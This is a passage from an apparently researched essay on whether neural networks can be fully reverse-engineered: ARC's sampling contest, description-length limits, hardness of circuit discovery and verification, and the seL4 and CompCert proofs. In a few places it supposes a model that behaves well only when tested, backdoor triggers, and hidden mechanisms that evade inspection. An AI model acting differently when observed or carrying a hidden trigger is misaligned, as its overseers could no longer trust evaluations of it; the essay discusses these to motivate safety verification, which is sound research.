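The other reader found that removing almost any neuron badly damages the network's accuracy, so it isn't safe to ignore the ones that nobody understands. They described the activations as moving along a spiral, where the angle indicates the position of the second-largest number, with a smaller correction that depends on whether the largest number came before or after it. To estimate accuracy from this, they would have had to deduce the correlations from the weights, but so far they had mostly observed them by running the network. They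 were still working on it, and had moved on to tracking which neurons are active at each step.

ARC points out that large language models can easily do these tasks. Anyone who hopes to understand such a model completely would also have to understand networks like this one.

### The contest with random sampling

Surprise accounting is demanding, so ARC now mostly uses a more practical test. It compares two methods of estimating a quantity such as a network's accuracy. One is to deduce a mechanistic estimate from the weights, and the other is to run the network on random inputs. The better method is the one with the smaller average squared error for the same amount of computing.

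Sampling is hard to beat because it is accurate and takes little compute. For the network with 432 parameters, 10,000 random lists are enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points, and running a network this small 10,000 times takes almost no compute. ARC has publicly challenged others to match sampling. For most of the larger networks in AlgZoo, ARC would consider success a major breakthrough.

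The Alignment Research Center admits that it has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The guiding rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. For example, someone who wants to know what fraction of the first billion or so whole numbers have an even number of prime factors might check 100 of them and find that 60 do. The sampling estimate is then 60%. A mechanistic estimate might start by assuming that each number independently has a 50% chance. The 100 results then determine the answer only for those 100 numbers, so the overall estimate stays almost exactly at 50%.

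The rule makes sense for a model that could have learned to behave well whenever it is being tested, because a sample of good behaviour would then be very weak evidence of how it behaves otherwise. It may seem unreasonable when applied to arithmetic. The rule also covers the model's parts, so a correlation between two neurons on 100 inputs does not justify assuming that they are correlated in general.

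ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle. So far the evidence comes mainly from untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights without running them.

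For a single ReLU neuron this is easy. If the input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling 10,000 inputs would estimate this with a typical error of about 0.006. A network with several layers is harder because the first layer's outputs no longer follow a bell curve and are no longer independent. Wu and colleagues track these changes with cumulants, numbers that summarise a distribution. The first cumulants are the means, the second are the variances and covariances, and the higher ones measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The method calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before. Tracking higher cumulants makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

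On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computing. Wu and colleagues also proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a small enough target error, the advantage grows in proportion to the width. The proof covers a simpler family of activation functions than ReLU.

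The method does especially well on the rare outputs that sampling misses. The Alignment Research Center reports that, with about as much computing as n samples would take, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for outputs 100 times rarer than one in n. This is the most promising part of the result for safety, although even a perfectly accurate probability would not show that something holds in every case.

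The new method does better against sampling on a count of arithmetic operations than on running time. It often takes longer than sampling on real hardware because nobody has optimised it. It also works less well on deeper networks. Wu and colleagues conjecture that its squared error grows no faster than (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers, n the width and K the highest order of cumulant. With K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 at the same width would make this limit 512 times larger. In 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a contest to improve on the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest's networks are 32 layers deep, according to *predicting a network without running*, a blog post by jamesrahenry, who followed the contest closely. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* also describes estimates that compete with sampling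 on random problems outside machine learning.

The largest gap is between random networks and trained ones, because training can make particular high-order cumulants important. An estimate for a trained network would need advice about which ones to track. The Alignment Research Center has reported some progress on trained networks with two layers. But in a later overview, one of its researchers wrote that the center didn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of using the structure that training produces.

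Nobody can yet make a useful estimate of this kind for large language models. *Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the organisation's executive director, gives the example of testing GPT-5.6 on randomly generated maths problems. Anyone can run the model and see that it solves most of them, but no one can predict its success rate by analysing how it works. The post estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

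## Can a large network have an explanation shorter than itself?

ARC's explanation of its ten-parameter network takes 40 bits, while the weights take 320 bits at 32 bits each. Complete reverse engineering would be a more realistic goal if large language models also had explanations far shorter than their weights. Some researchers doubt that they do, and the mathematics of description length settles part of the dispute.

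The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million bits that alternate between 0 and 1 have a very short program. A million coin tosses almost certainly don't, and one can show this by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. To save at least k bits, a program can be at most n − k bits long, and there are only

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1

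programs that short. Each prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 2ᵏ⁻¹ has a program that saves k bits or more. For a saving of just 21 bits, that is fewer than one in a million.

The choice of programming language makes little difference for long strings, because a fixed-length program can translate one language into another. A bigger difficulty is that no general procedure can calculate Kolmogorov complexity. Finding a short program shows that a string is compressible, but a failed search doesn't rule one out.

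### Trained weights are not random strings

The counting argument applies to strings picked at random, but training doesn't pick weights at random. Researchers have seen the weights of some small networks become simpler during training. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems only to memorise its training data for a long time and then suddenly starts to generalise. The network's description length typically falls at the same time.

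A network can have a very short description that explains almost nothing. Suppose a network learns to play Go only by playing against itself, starting from a fixed random seed. A program that contains the rules of Go, the training procedure and the seed can reproduce every weight exactly. The program might be a few pages long, but nobody could learn from reading it why the network picks one move over another.

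For a language model, such a program would also have to contain the training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model whose weights take up about 32 gigabytes and whose training text takes up about 7 terabytes. The program for that model would be over 200 times as long as the weights.

### The case for irreducibility

The computer scientist Rich Sutton wrote in the essay *The Bitter Lesson* that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and that people should stop looking for simple ways to think about them. His evidence is that general methods based on search and learning have repeatedly beaten systems built on human knowledge. This is a good reason not to design a mind by hand, but it is much weaker evidence that nobody can describe what a network has learned after training.

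In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) contrast noughts and crosses, which has 255,168 possible games but needs only three rules to never lose, with Go, where nobody knows a compact way to judge a position at a glance. Any small set of rules for Go leaves out others that still matter a lot. They expect networks with broad abilities to be even harder to compress, because the world is full of arbitrary details. People know, for instance, that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact.

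Lillicrap and Kording also report that researchers could not readily compress networks for ImageNet, a standard image classification test, below about 100,000 parameters, more than 200 times the size of the 432-parameter network that ARC has only partly explained. But failures to find a short description don't prove that none exists. Lillicrap and Kording present their view as a conjecture and accept that people may eventually understand such a network. Their Go example also depends on speed. A short program could play Go perfectly by searching every possible continuation, but it would never finish in practice.

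Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility is also about speed. A process is irreducible if the fastest way to find out what it does is to run it step by step. Nobody has shown that language models are irreducible, and even an irreducible process can have simple properties. If a program starts at 0 and adds either 2 or 4 at each step, its total is always even, however complicated the rule for choosing between them.

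In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) treats a model as a function from inputs to outputs and proves that an exact explanation can't be shorter than the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes it. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an exact explanation would itself be such a program. The limit could be far below the size of the weights. Reordering the neurons in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. In a 512-neuron layer, the order accounts for about 3,900 bits, which an explanation of the function can leave out.

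Rao also considers random functions, which assign a yes or no to each input independently. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs. This is too strong. An explanation could store 60% of the answers and use whichever answer is more common among the rest, which would be wrong on at most 20% of inputs.

The correct limit comes from adding a list of errors. If an explanation is wrong on a share δ of inputs, a list of its errors makes it exact. The list takes about

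H(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

bits per input. An exact description of a random function needs about one bit per input, so the explanation alone needs at least 1 − H(δ).

| Share of inputs the explanation gets wrong | Minimum length, as a share of the full table |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% |
| 50% | 0% |

Tolerating errors therefore makes a shorter explanation possible even for a random function. A trained network has patterns that an explanation can use, so its explanation may be much shorter still.

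### How much networks memorise

To find out how much incompressible information a network can hold, Morris and colleagues trained small transformers on random tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a model has memorised some of the data, its predictions make it possible to encode the data in fewer bits, and the number of bits saved measures how much it has memorised. As the researchers added data, the saving grew and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the saving was about 25 million bits, equal to the information in about 36,000 sequences.

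This sets a minimum length for any explanation that reproduces that model's predictions on its training data. Such an explanation could replace the model in the encoding, so the explanation and the encoded data together would fully describe the random tokens. By the counting argument, random tokens almost never have a description noticeably shorter than themselves. The explanation must therefore be at least about as long as the saving, 25 million bits.

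At the same rate, a network with 10 billion parameters could hold

10,000,000,000 × 3.6 / 8 = 4.5 billion bytes

of random data, or 4.5 gigabytes, and no explanation that reproduces all of it could be shorter. With one byte per character, it would fill 9,000 books of 500,000 characters each. The weights would take up 20 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so even this network could have an explanation less than a quarter as long as its weights.

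The 3.6 figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and other experiments give lower figures. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on biographies of invented people and measured how many bits of fact they stored. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels.

| Training data | Bits per parameter | Capacity of 10 billion parameters |
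|---|---|---|
| Random tokens (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 4.5 GB |
| Biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 2.5 GB |
| Biographies, each fact seen 100 times (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 1 | 1.25 GB |
| Random labels (*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*) | about 0.8 | about 1 GB |

All these figures estimate how much a network can hold, not how much incompressible information a chatbot contains. When Morris and colleagues trained models on more web text, the models memorised less about individual passages and learned more general patterns. With enough text, they completed passages from their training data no more often than passages they had never seen. But general knowledge also takes up space. A model that can name a country's capital has to store that name, even if it learned it from thousands of documents rather than by memorising one passage.

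In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Bojie Li of Pine AI looked for evidence of this in real models, using 1,400 questions about facts that range from famous to very obscure. A model can't work out the answers by reasoning, so it has to have stored them. Storing the year an institution was founded, for example, takes about 9 bits if there are 500 possible years. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size. Newer models did not know detectably more than older ones of the same size, although small models have become much better at reasoning. This suggests that skills compress much better than facts.

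### Treating facts as database entries

Researchers might explain the machinery that stores and uses facts and leave the facts themselves as a list, just as people can understand how to look up a number without memorising the phone book. Lillicrap and Kording suggest a similar division between compact principles and incompressible data. ARC accepts a lookup table as a good enough explanation of memorised facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total under surprise accounting.

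Whether this is enough depends on the claim. Suppose a network stores ten-digit phone numbers for a million people, which takes about 33 million bits. Someone might prove from the machinery alone that it returns only the number stored under the name requested. But to show that it never reveals the number of anyone in witness protection, they would have to check the entries. A computer could do this quickly if researchers could extract the entries as a list, so incompressible data can still be easy to check.

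Extracting such a list from a language model may be hard. Li's theory assumes that a model's parameters divide into those for facts, skills and language, but the experiments did not look for these groups in the weights. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could store about 2 bits per parameter even without MLPs, so facts don't have to be in one kind of component. They also conclude that models store knowledge very compactly across all their layers, since rounding each weight to 8 bits lost none of it.

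Some memorised items, such as a backdoor's trigger, affect how a model behaves as well as which facts it can recall. Understanding the machinery that uses these items isn't enough to predict their effects, just as someone who understands how a computer runs Python programs still has to read a particular program to know what it does. Before leaving an item unexplained, researchers would need to show that the machinery only reports it and never acts on it.

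### Casper's second challenge

In 2023, Stephen Casper, a researcher at MIT, set two challenges to test whether interpretability researchers could explain networks they had not chosen. For each, Casper wrote a short program that labelled inputs as 0 or 1, trained a network on the labels, and asked people to recover the program from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the first, which used images of handwritten digits.

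The second network was a one-layer transformer that labelled pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 112. Casper trained it on half of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and it labelled 98.6% of all pairs correctly. In *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explain how it did most of this. Each number in a pair adds to the totals along two directions in the residual stream. If both totals pass their thresholds, the label is 1.

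Their simplified version fixes the attention pattern at its average, so it needs only four lists of 114 numbers. It agrees with the network on 91.5% of pairs. They also used causal scrubbing on the full network to test the idea that only two yes-or-no values matter, and the network still labelled about 94% of pairs correctly. They argued that recovering Casper's program from the network was intractable, because the network had mostly memorised the training pairs and filled in the gaps between them.

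Casper shows in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that a short program of about 200 characters existed. We can compare three exact descriptions of the network's labels, counting 8 bits for each number or character and using H(δ) for the list of errors.

| Description | Bits for the rule | Bits for its errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of all the labels | 12,769 | 0 | 12,769 |
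| Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's four lists | about 3,600 | about 5,400 | about 9,000 |
| Casper's program | about 1,600 | about 1,400 | about 3,000 |

All three are much shorter than the network, whose MLP alone has about 262,000 weights. Casper's program is the shortest, but if Heimersheim and Hobbhahn are right, the network doesn't work that way.

Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk". He thinks the result counts against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs, and he expects little progress on thorough explanations of realistic models. He also noted that the solution doesn't explain why the network's mistakes cluster near curved boundaries between the labels. Another researcher who studied the network later argued that it has a coherent algorithm, based on a few patterns for each row of the grid of pairs. Four of its 1,024 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce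 98.7% of the network's labels. One small network with an artificial task can't settle how language models work, but it shows that a memorised table is hard to distinguish from an algorithm nobody has recognised yet.

### Which explanations have to be long

The limits on length are strictest for an explanation from which someone could calculate the network's exact output on every input. Such an explanation needs at least as many bits as the Kolmogorov complexity of the function the network computes. If the network has memorised gigabytes of arbitrary facts, the explanation must contain them in some form, though it could still be much shorter than the weights.

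An approximation can be shorter than the network, depending on how much error people accept and where the errors fall. A claim about every input needs an error limit that holds for every input, since the average error can be small even when the errors on rare inputs are large. Suppose a network outputs a harm score between 0 and 1, and an approximation predicts that score with an error of at most 0.1 on every input. If the approximation's score never exceeds 0.5, the network's score can't exceed 0.6. A short approximation with such a guarantee is possible for some networks, but leaving out rare facts to save space makes the guarantee harder to get.

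A single property of a network can have a short explanation even if the whole network does not. For example, an exact copy of a network with a billion random weights might take billions of bits, but if its last step is a ReLU, one line is enough to prove that its output is never negative. Other properties depend on every stored entry, as in the witness protection example. Nobody knows which kind of property "the model never deliberately deceives" is, partly because nobody has defined it in terms of a network's mechanisms.

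## How hard is it to compute mechanistic explanations?

Even if a network has a short explanation, researchers still have to find it. Suppose they want to identify the circuit, or set of parts, that produces some behaviour, and there are 100 candidate parts. Each part is either in the circuit or not, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible circuits, or about 10³⁰. A computer that tested a billion of them per second would need about 40 trillion years to test them all, and each additional part would double the time.

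A huge number of possibilities doesn't always make a problem hard. There are also 2¹⁰⁰ ways to choose from a list of 100 numbers, but taking all the positive ones gives the largest sum. This shortcut works because each number contributes the same amount whatever else is in the sum. The parts of a network interact, so it isn't obvious that finding a circuit has a similar shortcut.

### What counts as hard

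Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps finishes in 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" comes with a solution that is quick to check. For example, a completed sudoku is easy to check even if it was hard to solve. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would provide a fast method for every problem in NP. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP is called NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe none exists, though they haven't proved it.

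Some NP-hard problems are manageable when a certain number is small. Suppose a city wants to put cameras at no more than k junctions so that every street has a camera at one end or the other. One method takes about 2ᵏ steps multiplied by the size of the map. With 10 cameras and a map of size one million, that is about a billion steps, which a computer can do in seconds. Such problems are called fixed-parameter tractable. Finding k people in a social network who all know each other is probably not one of them, because in every known method the number of steps depends on the network's size raised to a power that grows with k.

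One might also settle for an approximate answer, such as a circuit slightly larger than the smallest one. A problem is inapproximable to within a given margin if no fast method can guarantee an answer that close.

### Searching for circuits

*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) works out how hard it is to find several kinds of circuit in an MLP, treating each neuron as a part.

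A sufficient circuit is a set of neurons that still produces the whole network's output when all the other neurons are removed. It is minimal if it doesn't contain a smaller sufficient circuit. A necessary circuit shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so removing it disables the behaviour even if the network has backup circuits. Someone who wanted to remove a harmful ability would therefore look for a necessary circuit.

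| What researchers want to find or check | For one given input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A sufficient circuit with at most k neurons | NP-complete | Harder than NP-complete |
| A minimal sufficient circuit with at most k neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A necessary circuit with at most k neurons | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| At most k neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
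| At most k neurons that switch the output when given activations from another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't work without | Tractable | Unknown |
| Neurons that are active on one set of examples and inactive on another | Tractable | Unknown |

Calling a problem "harder than NP-complete" relies on another standard conjecture. Researchers can check whether a circuit is sufficient for one input by running it once. To check that it is sufficient for every input, they have to rule out an enormous number of possible disagreements with the model. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference partly explains why circuits that match a model on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

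The hard problems in the table remain hard even when the network has few layers, small weights and few outputs, and when the circuit is small, so making networks shallower wouldn't remove the difficulty. Finding the smallest sufficient or necessary circuit is also inapproximable in all five senses Adolfi and colleagues considered. For instance, no fast method can guarantee finding a circuit with at most a fixed number of neurons more than the smallest.

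To study redundancy, researchers may want to know whether a behaviour survives the removal of any k neurons from a chosen group. This is hard to compute in general, but it is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the group. A group of 20 neurons has only about a million subsets to test, however large the network is.

It is easy to find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't work without. If we list 100 neurons in order and remove them one at a time from the end, some removal must stop the circuit from working, because the full list works and the empty list doesn't. Testing the first 50 neurons shows which half of the list contains that neuron, and repeating this halving finds it in about seven tests. The circuit made up of that neuron and those before it works, but many of its other neurons may be unnecessary.

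Removing neurons one at a time until any further removal would break the circuit is more thorough, but it can still leave neurons the circuit doesn't need. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example that includes three parts with values x₂, x₁ and x₁. The output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output always equals x₂. The circuit therefore still works if both copies are removed, even though removing only one breaks it.

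A safety guarantee doesn't require the smallest circuit, since a proof could refer to the whole network. People need small circuits mainly so they can read them. For enumerative safety, the difficulty of checking that a claim holds for every input matters more than the difficulty of finding the smallest circuit.

### Checking a claim about every input

The earlier example F = ReLU(A + B − 1) is an AND gate, and ReLU(1 − A) is a NOT gate. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses such gates to show that an MLP can imitate any logic circuit. Deciding whether some input makes an MLP output 1 is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether some combination of true and false values makes a logical formula true, which is the classic NP-complete problem.

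A safety claim has the opposite form, that no input produces the harmful output. If the claim is false, a single counterexample disproves it. Most theorists believe that, for some networks, a true claim of this form has no comparably short proof. Short proofs can still exist for particular networks, as the compact proofs about a small transformer show.

Barceló and colleagues also compared MLPs with simpler models. Suppose a model uses yes-or-no facts about a loan applicant to approve or reject the loan.

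| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Linear classifier | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse it? | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Do these facts settle it, whatever the others are? | Tractable | Tractable | As hard as NP-complete |
| Is there a set of at most k facts that settles it? | NP-complete | Tractable | Harder than NP-complete |
| How many ways of filling in the missing facts lead to approval? | Tractable | Hard | Hard |

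The results mostly support the common belief that neural networks are harder to interpret than simpler models, although even a decision tree can be hard to summarise. Barceló and colleagues also showed that, if a further conjecture holds and the precision of the weights is limited, the first question is harder for some networks with 36 layers than for those with six.

Researchers have nevertheless built tools that check claims about real networks. *Reluplex* (2017) describes one for networks of ReLU neurons, which either pass their input on unchanged or output zero. Once each neuron's case is fixed, the network is linear, and checking a claim about it is easy. But 300 neurons can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids trying most of them. It lets neurons break the ReLU rule temporarily, fixes the violations as it goes, and splits a neuron into its two cases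 only when it has to. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) notes that this splitting is often unnecessary. Reluplex verified properties of networks for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system, and could handle networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) later showed that such tools can't rely on a general shortcut. As the number of input dimensions grows, the running time of any exact method must grow almost as fast as that of brute force. One brute-force method checks each region of the input space in which the network is linear. A layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons can divide a two-dimensional input space into about 500,000 regions and a ten-dimensional one into about 3 × 10²³, and a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

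Even linear networks become hard to check if the weights can vary. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows that deciding whether some small change to a linear network's weights could cause a fault is at least NP-hard, however small the permitted changes are. A developer who rounds a model's weights to save memory might want to know whether changes that small could cause a fault.

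Hadad and colleagues used a modern verification tool to find circuits in small image classifiers. For each circuit, they used the tool to try to prove that its output never differed from the full network's by more than a set amount on any image within a small distance of some sample images. Only 10% to 47% of the circuits found by the usual method of testing samples met this standard, depending on the dataset. Circuits built with the verifier all met it and were only slightly larger, but they took between 3 and 50 minutes to find, compared with less than a second for the others. This is progress on guarantees, but only for images close to the samples, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification tools are still limited for state-of-the-art models.

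### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, a result from the 1950s, limits what can be checked about programs in general, but it does not show that checking a network is impossible. The theorem covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as never printing the word "yes". No procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property of this kind. This is because programs can run forever, and no general procedure can tell which ones will.

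This doesn't apply to a fixed network with inputs of limited length. The network always finishes after a fixed number of operations, and there are finitely many prompts, so any precisely defined question about its outputs is decidable by trying them all. But there are far too many prompts of even 20 tokens to test, so this is little help in practice.

The theorem could apply to an idealised AI agent with unlimited memory and running time. Even then, it would only rule out a method that works for every possible program. People can still prove that a particular program is safe, as they have done with some verified software.

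### Many circuits for one behaviour

A search may also turn up too many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough for them to test every candidate circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates. They also looked in the network for two known XOR algorithms. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and the other checks for "A without B" or "B without A". In total, 159 ways of matching these algorithms to the neurons passed a standard causal test perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

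The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but not to one. Méloux and colleagues accept that large language models may be different, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears in them.

Evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters that had different parts but were functionally interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in how to analyse a model and got circuits that were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer but less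 common when it was confident.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect alternative circuits. A large network has so many possible circuits that some with very different parts must add up to nearly the same result. If the model's answer scores clearly higher than the other options, a small difference won't change it.

As with dictionaries, having several valid explanations is fine in itself, but a safety guarantee can fail if researchers stop after finding the first. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a network in which two components, A and B, both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Each alone is a sufficient circuit, and both are minimal, so preferring small circuits doesn't help to choose between them. If the output were harmful, a researcher who found and disabled only A wouldn't prevent it, because B would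 still produce it.

Changing one part at a time reveals both A and B. If the input is 0, setting A to 1 changes the output, and so does setting B to 1. An explanation that includes only one of them mispredicts the result of one of these experiments. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest requiring an explanation to account for everything in the network and to justify anything it leaves out. This would make explanations more suitable for enumerative safety, but also harder to find.

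### Do trained networks avoid the worst case?

Most of these hardness results are worst-case, meaning they show only that no fast method works on every network. The hard examples might be artificial ones that training never produces. Cryptographers have also proved, under standard assumptions, that some networks can contain mechanisms that no efficient inspection would find. None of these results shows that a typical trained network is hard to explain.

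There is good precedent for optimism, since modern solvers often handle large logic problems even though the general problem is NP-complete. Adolfi and colleagues point out that researchers could translate some circuit searches into such problems. Part of Hadad and colleagues' method for finding the smallest circuits also relies on solving an NP-complete problem that solvers often handle well. Barceló and colleagues would like an analysis that focuses less on the worst case and more on what makes networks hard to interpret in practice.

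However, typical networks aren't necessarily easy. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) reports that exact verification stays hard when random noise disturbs the weights, which suggests that hard cases don't depend on finely tuned weights. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have structure that makes circuits easy to find, but they think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise, because existing methods often find circuits that are unfaithful or unnecessarily large.

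To support the optimistic view, researchers would need to identify a property that trained networks have, prove that it makes the search or the verification fast, and check that it still holds as models grow. They could also train networks to have such a property, an option that *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* raises. Even without a proof, it would be encouraging if the time needed to verify a fixed claim grew slowly as trained models got larger.

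The reply is also about typical networks rather than typical inputs. A developer needs a guarantee for only one network, which may well be an easy one, but a universal claim about that network still has to hold on its worst input.

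## What would full reverse engineering cost?

Nobody has fully reverse-engineered a large neural network, so there is no record of how much work it takes. The closest precedents come from software, where engineers have proved that a few complex programs follow their specifications on every possible input. A specification is a precise description of what a program should do.

### The seL4 kernel

A kernel is the core of an operating system. It has unlimited access to the hardware, so one mistake in it can compromise everything else on the computer. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code, which is close to the processor's own instructions. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) report a proof that the C code always follows the kernel's specification. They used a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

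The proof covers everything other programs could do to the kernel, including malicious requests. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop. Enumerative safety aims for universal claims like these.

The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each request does but not how the kernel does it. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures. The third description is the C code, which is the kernel itself. The team proved that the executable specification follows the abstract one and that the C code follows the executable one, so the C code also follows the abstract specification.

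| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| Developing tools and libraries for the proof | about 9 |
| Proving the results about seL4 itself | 11 |

The proof is 200,000 lines long, or 23 lines for every line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, estimates that a printed copy would be about half a metre thick. Klein and colleagues thought a similar proof for a new kernel would take about 6 person-years, given the tools already built.

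Much of the effort went into proving more than 150 invariants, which are facts that must stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the right type. Any part of the kernel could break an invariant that another part relies on, so the team had to check each one against the whole kernel.

Earlier use of the kernel had turned up 16 defects in the C code, and the proof revealed another 144. Most were simple mistakes such as typos, but many of the defects the project found could have crashed the kernel or made it insecure.

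Klein and colleagues assumed that the compiler, the hardware, the assembly code and about 1,200 lines of start-up code worked correctly. Later proofs for some versions cover the machine code, which removes the need to trust the compiler. The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years of use, nobody has found the verified code breaking its specification, but people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. This self-reported record is still useful evidence of what a proof can achieve and where risk remains.

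### The CompCert compiler

A compiler translates a program's source code into instructions for a processor. If the compiler has a bug, it can turn a correct program into a faulty one without warning. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes CompCert, a compiler for most of C. A machine-checked proof shows that when CompCert successfully translates a program, the translation behaves like the original, provided the original does nothing undefined, such as reading past the end of an array.

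The CompCert compiler translates a program in 14 passes. Leroy proved separately that each pass preserves the program's behaviour, so the whole sequence does too. The composition premise requires something similar for neural networks, but features come with no guarantee that still holds when they are combined.

The compiler and its proof took 42,000 lines and about 3 person-years. By 2011, they had grown to 50,000 lines and 4 person-years, according to Leroy's *Verifying a compiler* (2011). In a small set of tests, the compiled programs took only 12% longer to run than programs from a standard compiler with its usual optimisations.

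Leroy didn't have to prove every algorithm in CompCert correct. One pass assigns a program's variables to the processor's limited storage locations so that no two variables needed at the same time share one. Finding a good assignment is NP-hard in general, but checking one is easy, so CompCert uses ordinary, unproven code to find an assignment and a small, proven checker to confirm it. If the checker rejects the assignment, the compiler stops instead of producing a faulty program.

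Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, investigated where CompCert's remaining bugs were. They found none in the verified parts. Most were in the compiler's unverified last stage, which expands the final instructions and writes them out as text.

A few bugs came from incorrect descriptions of a processor. For example, one processor has an instruction that returns 0 if a program tries to read from a forbidden address. A modified version of CompCert treated every address outside the program's own data as forbidden. But the real processor forbids only whole blocks of memory, so it would allow some of those reads and return whatever was stored there. The proof was valid for a processor slightly different from the real one.

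Engineers who rely on CompCert take these limits seriously. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear safety system whose developers use CompCert but strictly avoid any extension that lacks a proof.

### Why a network is harder to verify

The seL4 and CompCert teams worked from specifications and wrote their programs with proofs in mind. The seL4 team left device drivers and decisions about memory allocation outside the kernel, and mostly prevented interruptions while the kernel was running. They could then prove facts about one function at a time.

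A trained network has no specification and no designed modules. Superposition can spread many features across the same neurons, so it is hard to prove anything about one part in isolation. Weight-sparse training is perhaps the nearest equivalent to designing a program for verification, but it makes networks far less efficient. A proof that a model never deliberately deceives would also need an exact definition of deliberate deception. Even seL4's proof can't show that the specification describes what users want. People can at least read the abstract specification, which is about a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

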